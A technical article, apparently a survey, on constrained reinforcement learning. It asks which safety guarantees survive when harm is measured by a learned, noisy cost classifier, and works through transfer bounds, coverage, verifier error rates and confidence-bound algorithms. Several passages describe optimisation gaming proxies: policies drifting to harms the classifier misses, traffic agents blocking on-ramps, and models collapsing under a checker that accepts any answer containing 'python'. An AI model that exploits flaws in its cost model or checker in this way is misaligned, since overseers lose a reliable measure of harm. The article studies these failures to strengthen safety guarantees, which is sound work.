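# Which constrained reinforcement learning guarantees survive learned, noisy cost models

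## What constrained reinforcement learning promises and assumes

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to do a task well while keeping some harm within a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with an algorithm adjusting the system's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, and a budget that the expected total cost must not exceed. Researchers developed it largely for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, and have since applied it to language models, notably in Safe RLHF, which learns its cost from human judgements of harmfulness.

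Many theorems about constrained reinforcement learning assume that the cost is known or that the algorithm can measure it reliably. When the cost comes from a trained classifier or a model of human opinion, it is sometimes wrong, and it is not obvious how much of a theorem still holds. That depends on what the theorem guarantees and what it assumes.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task by a set of states s (the situations that can arise), a set of actions a, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule of behaviour: for each state it gives the probability of choosing each action. Each action earns a reward r(s, a), and the usual measure of a policy is its expected total reward,

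J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

E denotes the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has in addition a cost c(s, a), whose expected total J_c(π) has the same form, and a budget d. The problem is to

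maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The formula has hardly changed since, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form. Many theorists, though, prefer episodes of a fixed number of steps, H, with no discounting. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, limit the long-run average cost per step. Some papers flip the sign and require a safety "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent.

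Much of the theory goes through one further object, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In the discounted setting it is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) includes the factor 1 − γ, which others omit, so that the weights μ_π(s, a) sum to one. The expected cost is then a weighted sum, J_c(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ). *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses the undiscounted version to turn the whole problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. When the cost is learned, an error in the cost of an action affects the expected cost in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, and this frequency changes during training.

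### An office agent with a 5% budget

Suppose an AI agent does office work such as answering mail, booking travel and filing documents, and earns a reward for each task it completes. Some of its actions do harm, such as mailing a confidential file to the wrong client or deleting a record that nobody can restore. The firm that runs it will accept a harmful action in at most 5% of tasks. Each task is one episode without discounting, and the first harmful action in a task has a cost of 1, while all other actions have a cost of 0. J_c(π) is then the probability that a task contains a harmful action, and d = 0.05.

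A careful reviewer who knows the client and the file decides whether an action is harmful, and that judgement is the true cost, c\*. The firm cannot pay a reviewer to watch every action, so it has reviewers label a few thousand and trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier's output is the cost model, ĉ, the only cost the training algorithm receives.

If every harmful action cost 1, instead of the cost being counted once per task, the budget would limit the expected number of harmful actions, which is stricter. An agent that ruins 2% of its tasks with five harmful actions each has harm in only 2% of tasks, but its expected count is 0.10, twice the budget. The probability of any harmful action is never more than the expected number of harmful actions, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this to show that limiting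 the expected count is a conservative way to limit the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a similar cost for humanoid and aerial robots. There too, meeting the limit on expected cost guarantees the limit on probability, but not the reverse, and the guarantee needs a small correction when costs are discounted.

A constraint on expected cost also allows the agent to use up its whole budget. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) shows how with a small CMDP, which is easy to adapt to office work. Suppose one task in five offers a shortcut that earns extra reward but does harm, and nothing else does harm. The best policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the times it is offered, which puts expected cost exactly at the limit, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. It chooses at random when to take it, as optimal policies in a CMDP sometimes must. So where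 reward and harm go together, optimisation leaves no margin for error in the cost.

### What the theorems promise

"Satisfies the constraint" can mean several different things. The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy after training. Simão and colleagues point out that this is enough when training happens in a perfect simulator, where violations harm no one.

Even so, the policy that a guarantee covers is often not the last one trained. The usual primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty on cost, tend to oscillate around the solution. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), the policy that provably converges is the mixture policy, which picks at random among all the policies produced during training. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning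 via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves zero violation only for the output policy, not for earlier ones.

When an agent learns in deployment, violations during training also matter, so many theorems bound the cumulative violation over K episodes. If π_k is the policy run in episode k, this violation can be measured by the signed sum Σ (J_c(π_k) − d), which lets a very safe episode offset an unsafe one, or by the sum of positive parts, Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), which doesn't. A bound on the positive sum implies a bound on the signed sum, but not the reverse. Efroni and colleagues bound the positive sum for their linear-programming algorithms but only the signed sum for their primal-dual ones.

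Suppose the office agent alternates between a policy that does no harm and one that does harm in 10% of tasks. The signed sum returns to zero after every second task, while the positive sum grows by 0.05 every other task and reaches 25 after a thousand. Müller and colleagues, who describe the same alternating pattern, proved that an efficient primal-dual algorithm can learn in an unknown CMDP while the positive sum grows slowly. Whether cancellation is a defect depends on the kind of harm. If the firm cares only about the share of bad tasks over the year, the signed sum measures that, but if a vehicle hits a wall, careful driving in the next episode does not make up for it.

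Cumulative bounds typically grow like √K, so the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks like 1/√K, and running a hundred times as many episodes cuts it to a tenth. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger guarantee in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses, every policy their algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extended this to problems with very many states, provided a linear model describes them. Both guarantees still concern each policy's expected cost, so an office agent with "zero constraint violation" in this sense may go on doing harm in one task out of twenty indefinitely if the budget allows that rate.

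*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires that, with high probability, the cost of the action taken at every step stays below a threshold. If harmless actions cost 0 and harmful ones cost 1, a threshold below 1 rules out every harmful action, so the 5% allowance disappears. Kitamura and colleagues consider such constraints too conservative for some purposes. A drone, for example, may briefly draw a lot of power as long as its battery lasts.

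Per-step safety is the strongest of these guarantees, provided the thresholds match. A limit of d/H on each of H steps keeps the total within d, so no episode violates the budget and the cumulative violation is zero under either way of counting. If the signed sum is small, the mixture policy is within the budget or close to it. Guarantees about the final policy don't fit neatly into this order, because a cumulative bound allows a bad final policy, and a theorem about the final policy doesn't limit violations by earlier ones.

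A constraint can apply to the average over runs or to every single run. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats total-cost constraints that must hold almost surely (with probability one), which is stricter than holding in expectation. Much of the software in common use guarantees neither. In their table of methods, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for several of the best-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian.

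### What the theorems assume

The Slater condition requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare, meaning J_c(π) ≤ d − ξ for some positive slack ξ, but nobody needs to know which policy does. For example, if an office agent that asks for confirmation before every outgoing action does harm in 1% of tasks, the condition holds with slack of at least 0.04. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses the condition to prove that penalizing cost with a suitable weight gives the same optimal value as imposing the constraint. Primal-dual methods rely on this result.

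Theorems that rule out violation in every episode also require the designer to give the algorithm a safe policy at the start, since otherwise its first attempt could break the limit. Liu and colleagues prove zero violation when the algorithm is given a strictly safe policy. When it knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, they prove that total violation stays below a constant however long training runs, but their measure of the total lets episodes below the limit offset violations in others. In both cases, the leading term of the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the slack.

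| Assumption | In plain words | Kind of theorem that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Known cost | The algorithm can look up the true cost of any action in any state. | Planning in a fully specified CMDP; zero-violation results that start from an expert's model of safety, as in Simão and colleagues |
| Deterministic cost | The same action in the same state always has the same cost. | Almost-sure and every-step constraints that limit c(s, a) itself |
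| Exact evaluation | The algorithm can obtain the exact expected cost of any policy, with no sampling error. | Convergence of the last policy in a primal-dual method, as in one theorem of Müller and colleagues |
| Realizability | The functions that the algorithm can fit include the true cost, or the true cost value function (expected future cost from each state). | Learning with linear models, as in Amani and colleagues |
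| Coverage | The data include enough of the situations that the final policy will visit. | Training on a fixed dataset or a fixed stock of labels |
| Slater condition | Some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. | Duality and primal-dual convergence |
| Known safe starting policy or action | The designer can supply behaviour that is safe from the first step. | Zero violation in every episode (a safe policy); safety at every step (a safe action in each state) |
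| Unchanging environment | The true costs and the probabilities of next states stay the same from one episode to the next. | Most bounds on violation during learning |

Liu and colleagues call their model non-stationary because its rules may differ from one step of an episode to the next. But the rules for a given step, such as step 3, are the same in every episode. This is a real restriction for an office agent whose clients, software and confidentiality rules change from month to month.

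### Theorems for unknown costs

Since at least 2020, some safe-RL theorems have not assumed a known cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) remarks that successful existing methods "predominantly rely on explicitly defined cost functions", which is a fair description of common practice but wrong as a description of the theorems. Such descriptions encourage people to believe, as they often do, that the theory always assumes a known cost.

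Efroni and colleagues model the cost of an action as a random draw whose unknown mean the algorithm must estimate. Zheng and Ratliff assume known transitions between states but unknown costs, and prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs meets the constraint. Liu and colleagues treat transitions, rewards and costs as all unknown. Amani and colleagues learn a linear cost from noisy readings. Kitamura and colleagues assume known costs, but only "for simplicity", and call the extension to unknown random costs straightforward. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the constraint violation of policies learned from human feedback.

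The theorems of 2020 and 2021 instead assume that each reading of the cost equals the true cost plus noise that averages to zero. This assumption is narrower, but more troublesome for a classifier. Liu and colleagues state it formally, while Efroni and colleagues define the cost as the mean of the readings, so the assumption holds by definition. Under this assumption, enough repeated readings reveal c\* to any accuracy. But a classifier that mistakes a certain kind of harmful mail for harmless makes the same mistake on every reading, so repetition doesn't correct it.

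### How a cost signal can be wrong

Zero-mean noise is the mild case because averaging reduces it. Reviewers who grade the seriousness of the same action on a continuous scale will give different grades. If their errors are independent and have zero mean, the average grade converges to the true value, with a typical error proportional to one over the square root of the number of grades.

Bias is error that averaging does not remove. It can be present in the cost readings, as with the classifier and the mail, or arise later, when the algorithm estimates expected total cost from those readings. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimates of that total as a key factor in violations during training. The direction of the bias matters because a cost model that reads too low allows harm,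 while one that reads too high makes the policy give up reward unnecessarily.

Randomly flipped labels bias the average label. Suppose harmless actions should be labeled 0 and harmful ones 1, but reviewers flip 10% of each at random. The average label is then 0.1 for a harmless action and 0.9 for a harmful one, however many reviewers label it. Because the only possible labels are 0 and 1, errors can only raise the label of a harmless action and lower that of a harmful one, so the errors on any one action cannot cancel. A majority vote among many independent reviewers would recover the right label here, but it would not help if the reviewers shared a misunderstanding about which files are confidential.

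Finally, the error can grow as training changes the policy. A classifier is usually most reliable on actions like those in its training data, and optimisation may lead the policy away from them. For instance, an office agent might start sharing files through calendar invitations when no labelled example involved a calendar. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn a cost from an evaluator's feedback between rounds of training. The policy reaches states that the earlier feedback did not include, where the cost model is prone to errors, so they go back to the evaluator whenever a trajectory contains enough new states.

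### A guarantee about ĉ or about c\*

A classifier with fixed weights satisfies some of the assumptions in the table. It returns a number for any action, so ĉ is a known cost, and if it always returns the same number for the same action, ĉ is also deterministic. If a theorem's other assumptions also hold for ĉ, the theorem guarantees that J_ĉ(π) ≤ d. The policy is then proxy-feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraint as the cost model measures it. The firm wanted J_c\*(π) ≤ d, and a theorem about a generic cost c does not show that the first bound implies the second. If the classifier misses one harmful task in five and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 5% is a true rate of 6.25%. Assumptions that hold for ĉ may also fail for c\*. A policy with slack under ĉ may have none under c\*, and a starting policy that passes the classifier may not be safe.

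Meeting the budget on the learned cost ĉ sometimes guarantees meeting it on the true cost c\*. Chirra and colleagues show their evaluator a stretch of behaviour and collect one label for all of it, "unsafe" if any state in it was unsafe. They apply that label to every state-action pair in the stretch, and the learned cost flags the pairs that appear more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. Truly unsafe pairs never appear in a stretch labelled safe, so the ideal learned cost always flags them, along with some harmless pairs that tend to occur alongside them. The ideal ĉ therefore never falls below c\*, and any policy within budget on ĉ is also within budget on c\*.

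The argument assumes that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe state and that feedback reaches every state, a very demanding form of coverage. It also assumes that the cost model solves the fitting problem perfectly, whereas in practice Chirra and colleagues fit a neural network. If the evaluator overlooks one type of harm, ĉ can fall below c\*. A proxy-feasible policy can then exceed the true budget by an amount that depends on the size of the error and how often the policy encounters it.

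## How errors in the cost model become constraint violations

For any policy, an exact formula gives the difference between its expected cost under the true cost function c\* and its expected cost under the cost model ĉ. Turning a guarantee about ĉ into one about c\* requires a bound on that difference.

### The transfer identity

Take one policy π and compute its expected total cost twice, once with c\* and once with ĉ. Both totals are sums weighted by the same occupancy measure μ_π, so subtracting one from the other gives

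J_c\*(π) − J_ĉ(π) = E_{μ_π}[c\* − ĉ] / (1 − γ),

where E_{μ_π} is the average over states and actions in proportion to how often π visits them. The identity holds for any cost model, however the designer built it. Overestimates in one place cancel underestimates in another, and errors on actions that π never takes don't matter. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps over which cost accumulates, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. In undiscounted episodes of H steps, H takes its place.

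The identity assumes that the policy runs in the real environment. For policies evaluated inside a learned simulator, the bound in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) has an extra term for errors in the predicted next state, with a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a simulator that misplaces 0.02% of the next-state probability can shift the total cost by about 2, as much as a cost error of 0.02 at every step.

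### Tightening the budget

Suppose ĉ is never wrong by more than ε, whatever the state and action. The average error cannot exceed ε under any policy, so

|J_c\*(π) − J_ĉ(π)| ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2, so a policy that just meets a budget of 5 on ĉ may have a true cost of 7. Training with a budget of 3 prevents this violation, because any policy with a measured cost of at most 3 has a true cost of at most 5. Only underestimates cause violations, so this guarantee requires only that c\* never exceed ĉ by more than ε. With the ideal cost model of Chirra and colleagues, which never falls below c\*, the budget needs no tightening.

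Tightening the budget also matters for bounds on cumulative violation. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the violation measured by ĉ, counting only the positive parts, grows like √K over K episodes. If the budget stays at 5, each episode can add another 2 of unmeasured violation, or 2,000 over a thousand episodes, so the true total can grow in proportion to K. If the algorithm trains with a budget of 3, the √K bound applies to true violations of the budget of 5.

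The theorem's other assumptions must then hold for the tighter budget. The Slater condition, for instance, now requires a policy with a measured cost below 3, and any policy with a true cost below 1 is sure to qualify. Tightening usually reduces reward. At ε = 0.05 the training budget reaches zero, and for larger ε no policy can meet it unless ĉ is sometimes negative.

Uniform bounds on error are hard to obtain. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and gets a single action wrong, then ε = 1, and the bound on the gap is 100, the largest total cost possible. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that, in many realistic cases, a reward that stands in for a true objective is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so theories that assume a constant limit on the error don't apply. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short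 commutes as long as cars behave like ordinary human drivers. Optimising it leads the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

### Why test accuracy does not supply ε

A designer usually has the classifier's accuracy on a test set rather than ε. Accuracy is an average over the test examples, whereas ε is a maximum over everything a policy might do. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They are discussing simulators, but the same is true of cost models.

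Suppose a classifier labels 99% of test actions correctly, and the other 1% are harmful calendar invitations that it scores as harmless. For a policy that behaves like the test data, the classifier underestimates cost by an average of 0.01 per step, or a discounted total of 1 when γ = 0.99. If training the policy raises the share of these invitations to 10% of actions, the underestimate grows to 0.10 per step and 10 in total, twice the budget of 5, even though the classifier and its test score have not changed.

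### Average error and coverage

Average error can still give a guarantee if the data resemble what the final policy does. Let ν(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions in the data on which the designer measures the error. If ν is positive wherever μ_π is, multiplying and dividing by ν turns an average over the policy's behaviour into a weighted average over the data:

E_{μ_π}[c\* − ĉ] = E_ν[(μ_π/ν)(c\* − ĉ)].

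This step is called a change of measure. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, then gives

|E_{μ_π}[c\* − ĉ]| ≤ √C_π × √E_ν[(c\* − ĉ)²], where C_π = E_ν[(μ_π/ν)²].

The second factor is the root-mean-square error of the cost model on the data. The coverage coefficient, C_π, equals 1 when the policy visits each state-action pair as often as it occurs in the data, and grows as the policy concentrates on pairs that are rare in the data.

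If a policy spends all its time on actions that make up 1% of the data, in the same proportions as in the data, the ratio μ_π/ν is 100 for those actions and C_π = 0.01 × 100² = 100. With a root-mean-square error of 0.02 on the data, the error under the policy can be as large as √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 per step, which allows a violation of 20 at γ = 0.99. A cost model that is 0.2 too low on that 1% of the data and perfect elsewhere reaches this bound, since its root-mean-square error is exactly 0.02. Tightening a budget of 5 cannot make up for a gap of 20. Reducing the gap to 2 would require reducing the error on the data to 0.002.

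For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the root-mean-square error is the square root of the error rate, so 99% accuracy gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.02 requires 99.96% accuracy. Dann and colleagues measure coverage in a way that suits such classifiers better. They assume that the ratio μ_π/ν never exceeds a constant κ, and the gap is then at most κ times the average absolute error on the data, divided by 1 − γ. In the calendar example, κ is 10 and the average absolute error is 0.01, so the bound is 10, which equals the actual gap.

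Coverage also affects how much data a designer needs. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse a writing assistant whose cost is the amount that users change its drafts, in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They fit a cost model to past edits by least squares. One term in the amount of data their theorem requires is proportional to the best policy's coverage coefficient, in a version for tasks with a single decision. The theorem applies to an algorithm that uses a pessimistic cost estimate, but they found this algorithm too hard to implement and did not test it.

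If the policy does something that never appears in the data, C_π is infinite and the bound is vacuous. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering the worst true reward consistent with a known correlation between proxy and true reward under a reference policy. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation does not limit the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does.

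A high correlation doesn't help much either when coverage is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound for rewards. Rewritten for costs, it limits how far the true cost can rise above that of a base policy. Suppose the base policy does harm at 5% of steps, ĉ has a correlation of 0.9 with c\* under that policy, and a new policy has the same measured cost as the base policy. If C_π relative to the base policy is 1.1, the new policy does harm at no more than about 8.3% of steps. If C_π is 100, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any rate of harm.

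This suggests penalising a policy for moving away from the data, but not every such penalty keeps C_π small. Language model training commonly penalises the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If training raises the probability of one kind of action from one in a million to one in a hundred, C_π rises from 1 to about 100, but the KL divergence stays below 0.1.

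Comparing only the action probabilities in each state is also insufficient in long tasks, because small changes accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The base policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand, and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. Penalising changes in action probabilities gave −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. Both penalty results use the best penalty strength they tried, and selecting it requires access to the true reward.

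### Correcting for known error rates

For a classifier with only two outputs, there is a more direct approach. Suppose the firm's classifier judges whole tasks. It wrongly flags a fraction a of harmless tasks (the false-alarm rate) and wrongly passes a fraction m of harmful ones (the miss rate). If a fraction p of tasks is truly harmful, the fraction it flags is

q = a(1 − p) + (1 − m)p = a + (1 − a − m)p,

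and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − m).

With a = 2% and m = 10%, a true rate of 5% produces a flagged rate of 2% + 0.88 × 5% = 6.4%. To hold true harm to 5%, the firm should set the limit on flagged tasks at 6.4%. A limit of 5% would be stricter than necessary, since it corresponds to a true rate of about 3.4%. The error rates must be measured over the same unit as the budget. If the classifier judged single actions, wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, and made its errors independently, it would flag about a third of all harmless 20-action tasks.

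The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the false-alarm rate is really 1% instead of 2%, a reading of 6.4% means a true rate of 6.1%, which is over the budget. A change in the miss rate can cause a much larger error. If training moves the policy towards kinds of harm that the classifier misses 60% of the time, the same reading means a true rate of (6.4% − 2%) / 0.38, or about 11.6%, and nothing in the classifier's output shows that the miss rate has changed.

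### The error rates at which training goes wrong

The factor 1 − a − m also determines whether lowering the measured rate lowers the true one. If a + m is less than 1 and a and m stay fixed, p and q rise and fall together. If a + m is greater than 1, the classifier flags harmless tasks more often than harmful ones, and a policy that reduces its flagged rate does more harm.

Several groups tested this in 2026 on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models on mathematics or programming by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. Here the counterpart of a missed violation is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and the counterpart of a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the factor J (unrelated to the J that denotes expected total reward or cost). They analyse GRPO, a method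 that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − a and a wrong one earns m, so the difference is exactly J. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training as

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

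To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The results are averages over five runs, measured after two passes through the training data.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
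|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The experiments clearly show the change of direction at J = 0. They offer less support for a second prediction, that noise with positive J slows learning without lowering final accuracy, because the runs ended before accuracy levelled off. When training includes a KL penalty, the theory itself predicts that this noise lowers final accuracy.

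At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the late-stage learning rates they cite imply the opposite. Their equation does predict the result early in training. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast when all the checker's errors are rejections of right answers as when they are all acceptances of wrong ones, because rewards vary less when the errors are rejections.

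A positive J is only weak assurance that a constraint holds. It means that lowering the measured rate also lowers the true rate, but an algorithm with a budget stops lowering the measured rate once it is within budget. For example, a detector with no false alarms and a 70% miss rate has J = 0.3, and when it measures a rate of 5%, the true rate is 16.7%.

Other experiments differ on how much noise is tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to program and found average losses of at most 1 percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, and at most about 2 points at 30%. They warn that their confidence intervals include larger losses and that their results don't establish a general threshold. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe an experiment that flipped the rewards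 of whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. So a positive J does not guarantee success even when the errors are random.

Some of the apparent tolerance to noise may arise because data described as noisy contain fewer errors than assumed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this by training on data from which a second check had removed correct answers mislabelled as wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and that performance fell steadily as the share of truly wrong answers rose. A firm that estimates the rates a and m from unreliable labels has the same problem, because its correction uses the wrong values.

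These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but in practice they change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that made systematic errors, which depend on what the answer looks like. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so a good J before training does not rule it out.

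Gupta and Joshi also report a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. For J to be positive, the checker must accept more than 32% of right answers in the first case and more than 83% in the second.

### When a guarantee about ĉ carries over to c\*

A designer can turn the budget d on the true cost into a limit on the measured cost under any of three conditions. In the table, e is the root-mean-square error on the data, and in the last row d is a limit on the fraction of harmful tasks.

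| Condition | Limit on the measured cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error: c\* exceeds ĉ by at most ε for every state and action | J_ĉ(π) ≤ d − ε/(1 − γ) | A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 misses even one kind of harmful action |
| Average error plus coverage: the designer knows e and a limit on C_π | J_ĉ(π) ≤ d − √C_π × e/(1 − γ) | The policy moves to actions that are rare or absent in the data |
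| Known and stable error rates: a and m hold for the policy's own tasks, and a + m < 1 | q ≤ a + (1 − a − m)d | Training changes the kinds of harm the policy does, and with them the miss rate |

A uniform bound covers every policy at once, including those an algorithm runs before reaching its final policy, so it suits theorems about violations during training. The other two conditions must hold separately for each policy the theorem covers.

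Coverage poses another difficulty because C_π depends on the policy, which the designer doesn't know until training ends. The designer can try to limit C_π during training, as with the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, but this requires estimating the divergence with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and that network also makes errors. To check that a and m still hold for the final policy, the designer needs trusted labels on that policy's own tasks, and a random sample of those labels would also give a direct estimate of the true rate of harm.

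## Random noise in the cost signal and confidence bounds

The bounds in the previous section treat the cost model as fixed. Many algorithms instead keep measuring the cost while they learn. If the measurement errors average to zero and the algorithm can return to the same situation many times, its estimate approaches c\*. Guarantees about the true cost then don't require the cost to be known or deterministic.

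### How many readings are enough

Take one action in one state. Suppose that each reading of its cost lies between 0 and 1, that the readings are independent, and that their mean is c\*(s, a). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n readings, ĉ, is far from that mean:

P(|ĉ − c\*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error,

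ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) and a margin of 0.05, n must be at least ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060. The margin shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many readings. The inequality holds even if every reading is 0 or 1.

A safety guarantee needs every margin to hold at once. With 100 state-action pairs, dividing the 1% chance of failure among them raises the requirement to about 1,980 readings each. An algorithm that checks its estimates repeatedly must also allow for all those checks. Zheng and Ratliff do so with a margin that, for a single cost, is

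√( ln(2SAπ²t³ / (3δ)) / (2n) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of steps so far, and π is the number 3.14 rather than a policy. With 100 pairs and a million steps, a margin of 0.05 takes about 10,500 readings per pair, roughly ten times as many as for one estimate checked once.

### One algorithm, step by step

Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, starts with a baseline policy that the designer knows to be safe. It works in episodes of increasing length, and in episode k it does the following:

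1. It runs the baseline policy for h steps, recording a noisy reward and a noisy cost at each step.
2. For every state-action pair, it averages all the rewards and costs recorded so far.
3. It adds the margin to both averages, with a maximum of 1. The reward estimate is then optimistic and the cost estimate pessimistic.
4. It solves a linear program for the occupancy measure with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.
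5. It converts the solution into a policy, runs that policy for (k − 1)h steps, and starts the next episode.

The baseline takes up 1/k of episode k, so its share falls to 10% by the tenth episode and 1% by the hundredth.

If all the margins hold, the pessimistic cost is at least the true mean cost for every state-action pair. Any policy's true expected cost is then at most its pessimistic cost, which the linear program keeps within the budget. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs stays within the budget under the true cost c\*. The algorithm computes its own error from the number of readings, so the designer doesn't have to supply a uniform error ε.

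A state-action pair that the algorithm has never tried has a pessimistic cost of 1, so a policy can include it only as far as the budget allows. Its optimistic reward is also 1, which encourages the algorithm to try it within that limit. Trying it shrinks the confidence margins on both estimates. Zheng and Ratliff prove that regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T steps. The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks only like T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps.

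The proof assumes that the linear program always has a solution, but Zheng and Ratliff do not guarantee one in the first episode. In practice they run the baseline until the baseline itself passes the pessimistic test. Suppose each office task is a single decision and the limit on harm is 5%. A baseline that does harm in 1% of tasks passes once the margin falls to 4 percentage points, which takes about 1,660 tasks with the simple margin above. A baseline that does harm in 4% of tasks needs a margin of 1 point, which takes about 26,500 tasks.

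C-UCRL also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of next states. If it has to estimate them, a policy can have an acceptable pessimistic cost in the estimated environment and still exceed the budget in the real one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, add a further term to the cost of each state-action pair, large enough to cover this error. They assume that observed costs equal the true cost plus zero-mean noise, and they guarantee that, with high probability, no policy exceeds the budget in any episode. The term should be as small as possible because excessive pessimism reduces reward. Their version lowers the best earlier regret bound by a factor of about √H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so the factor is about 10 for episodes of 100 steps.

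### A small violation or none

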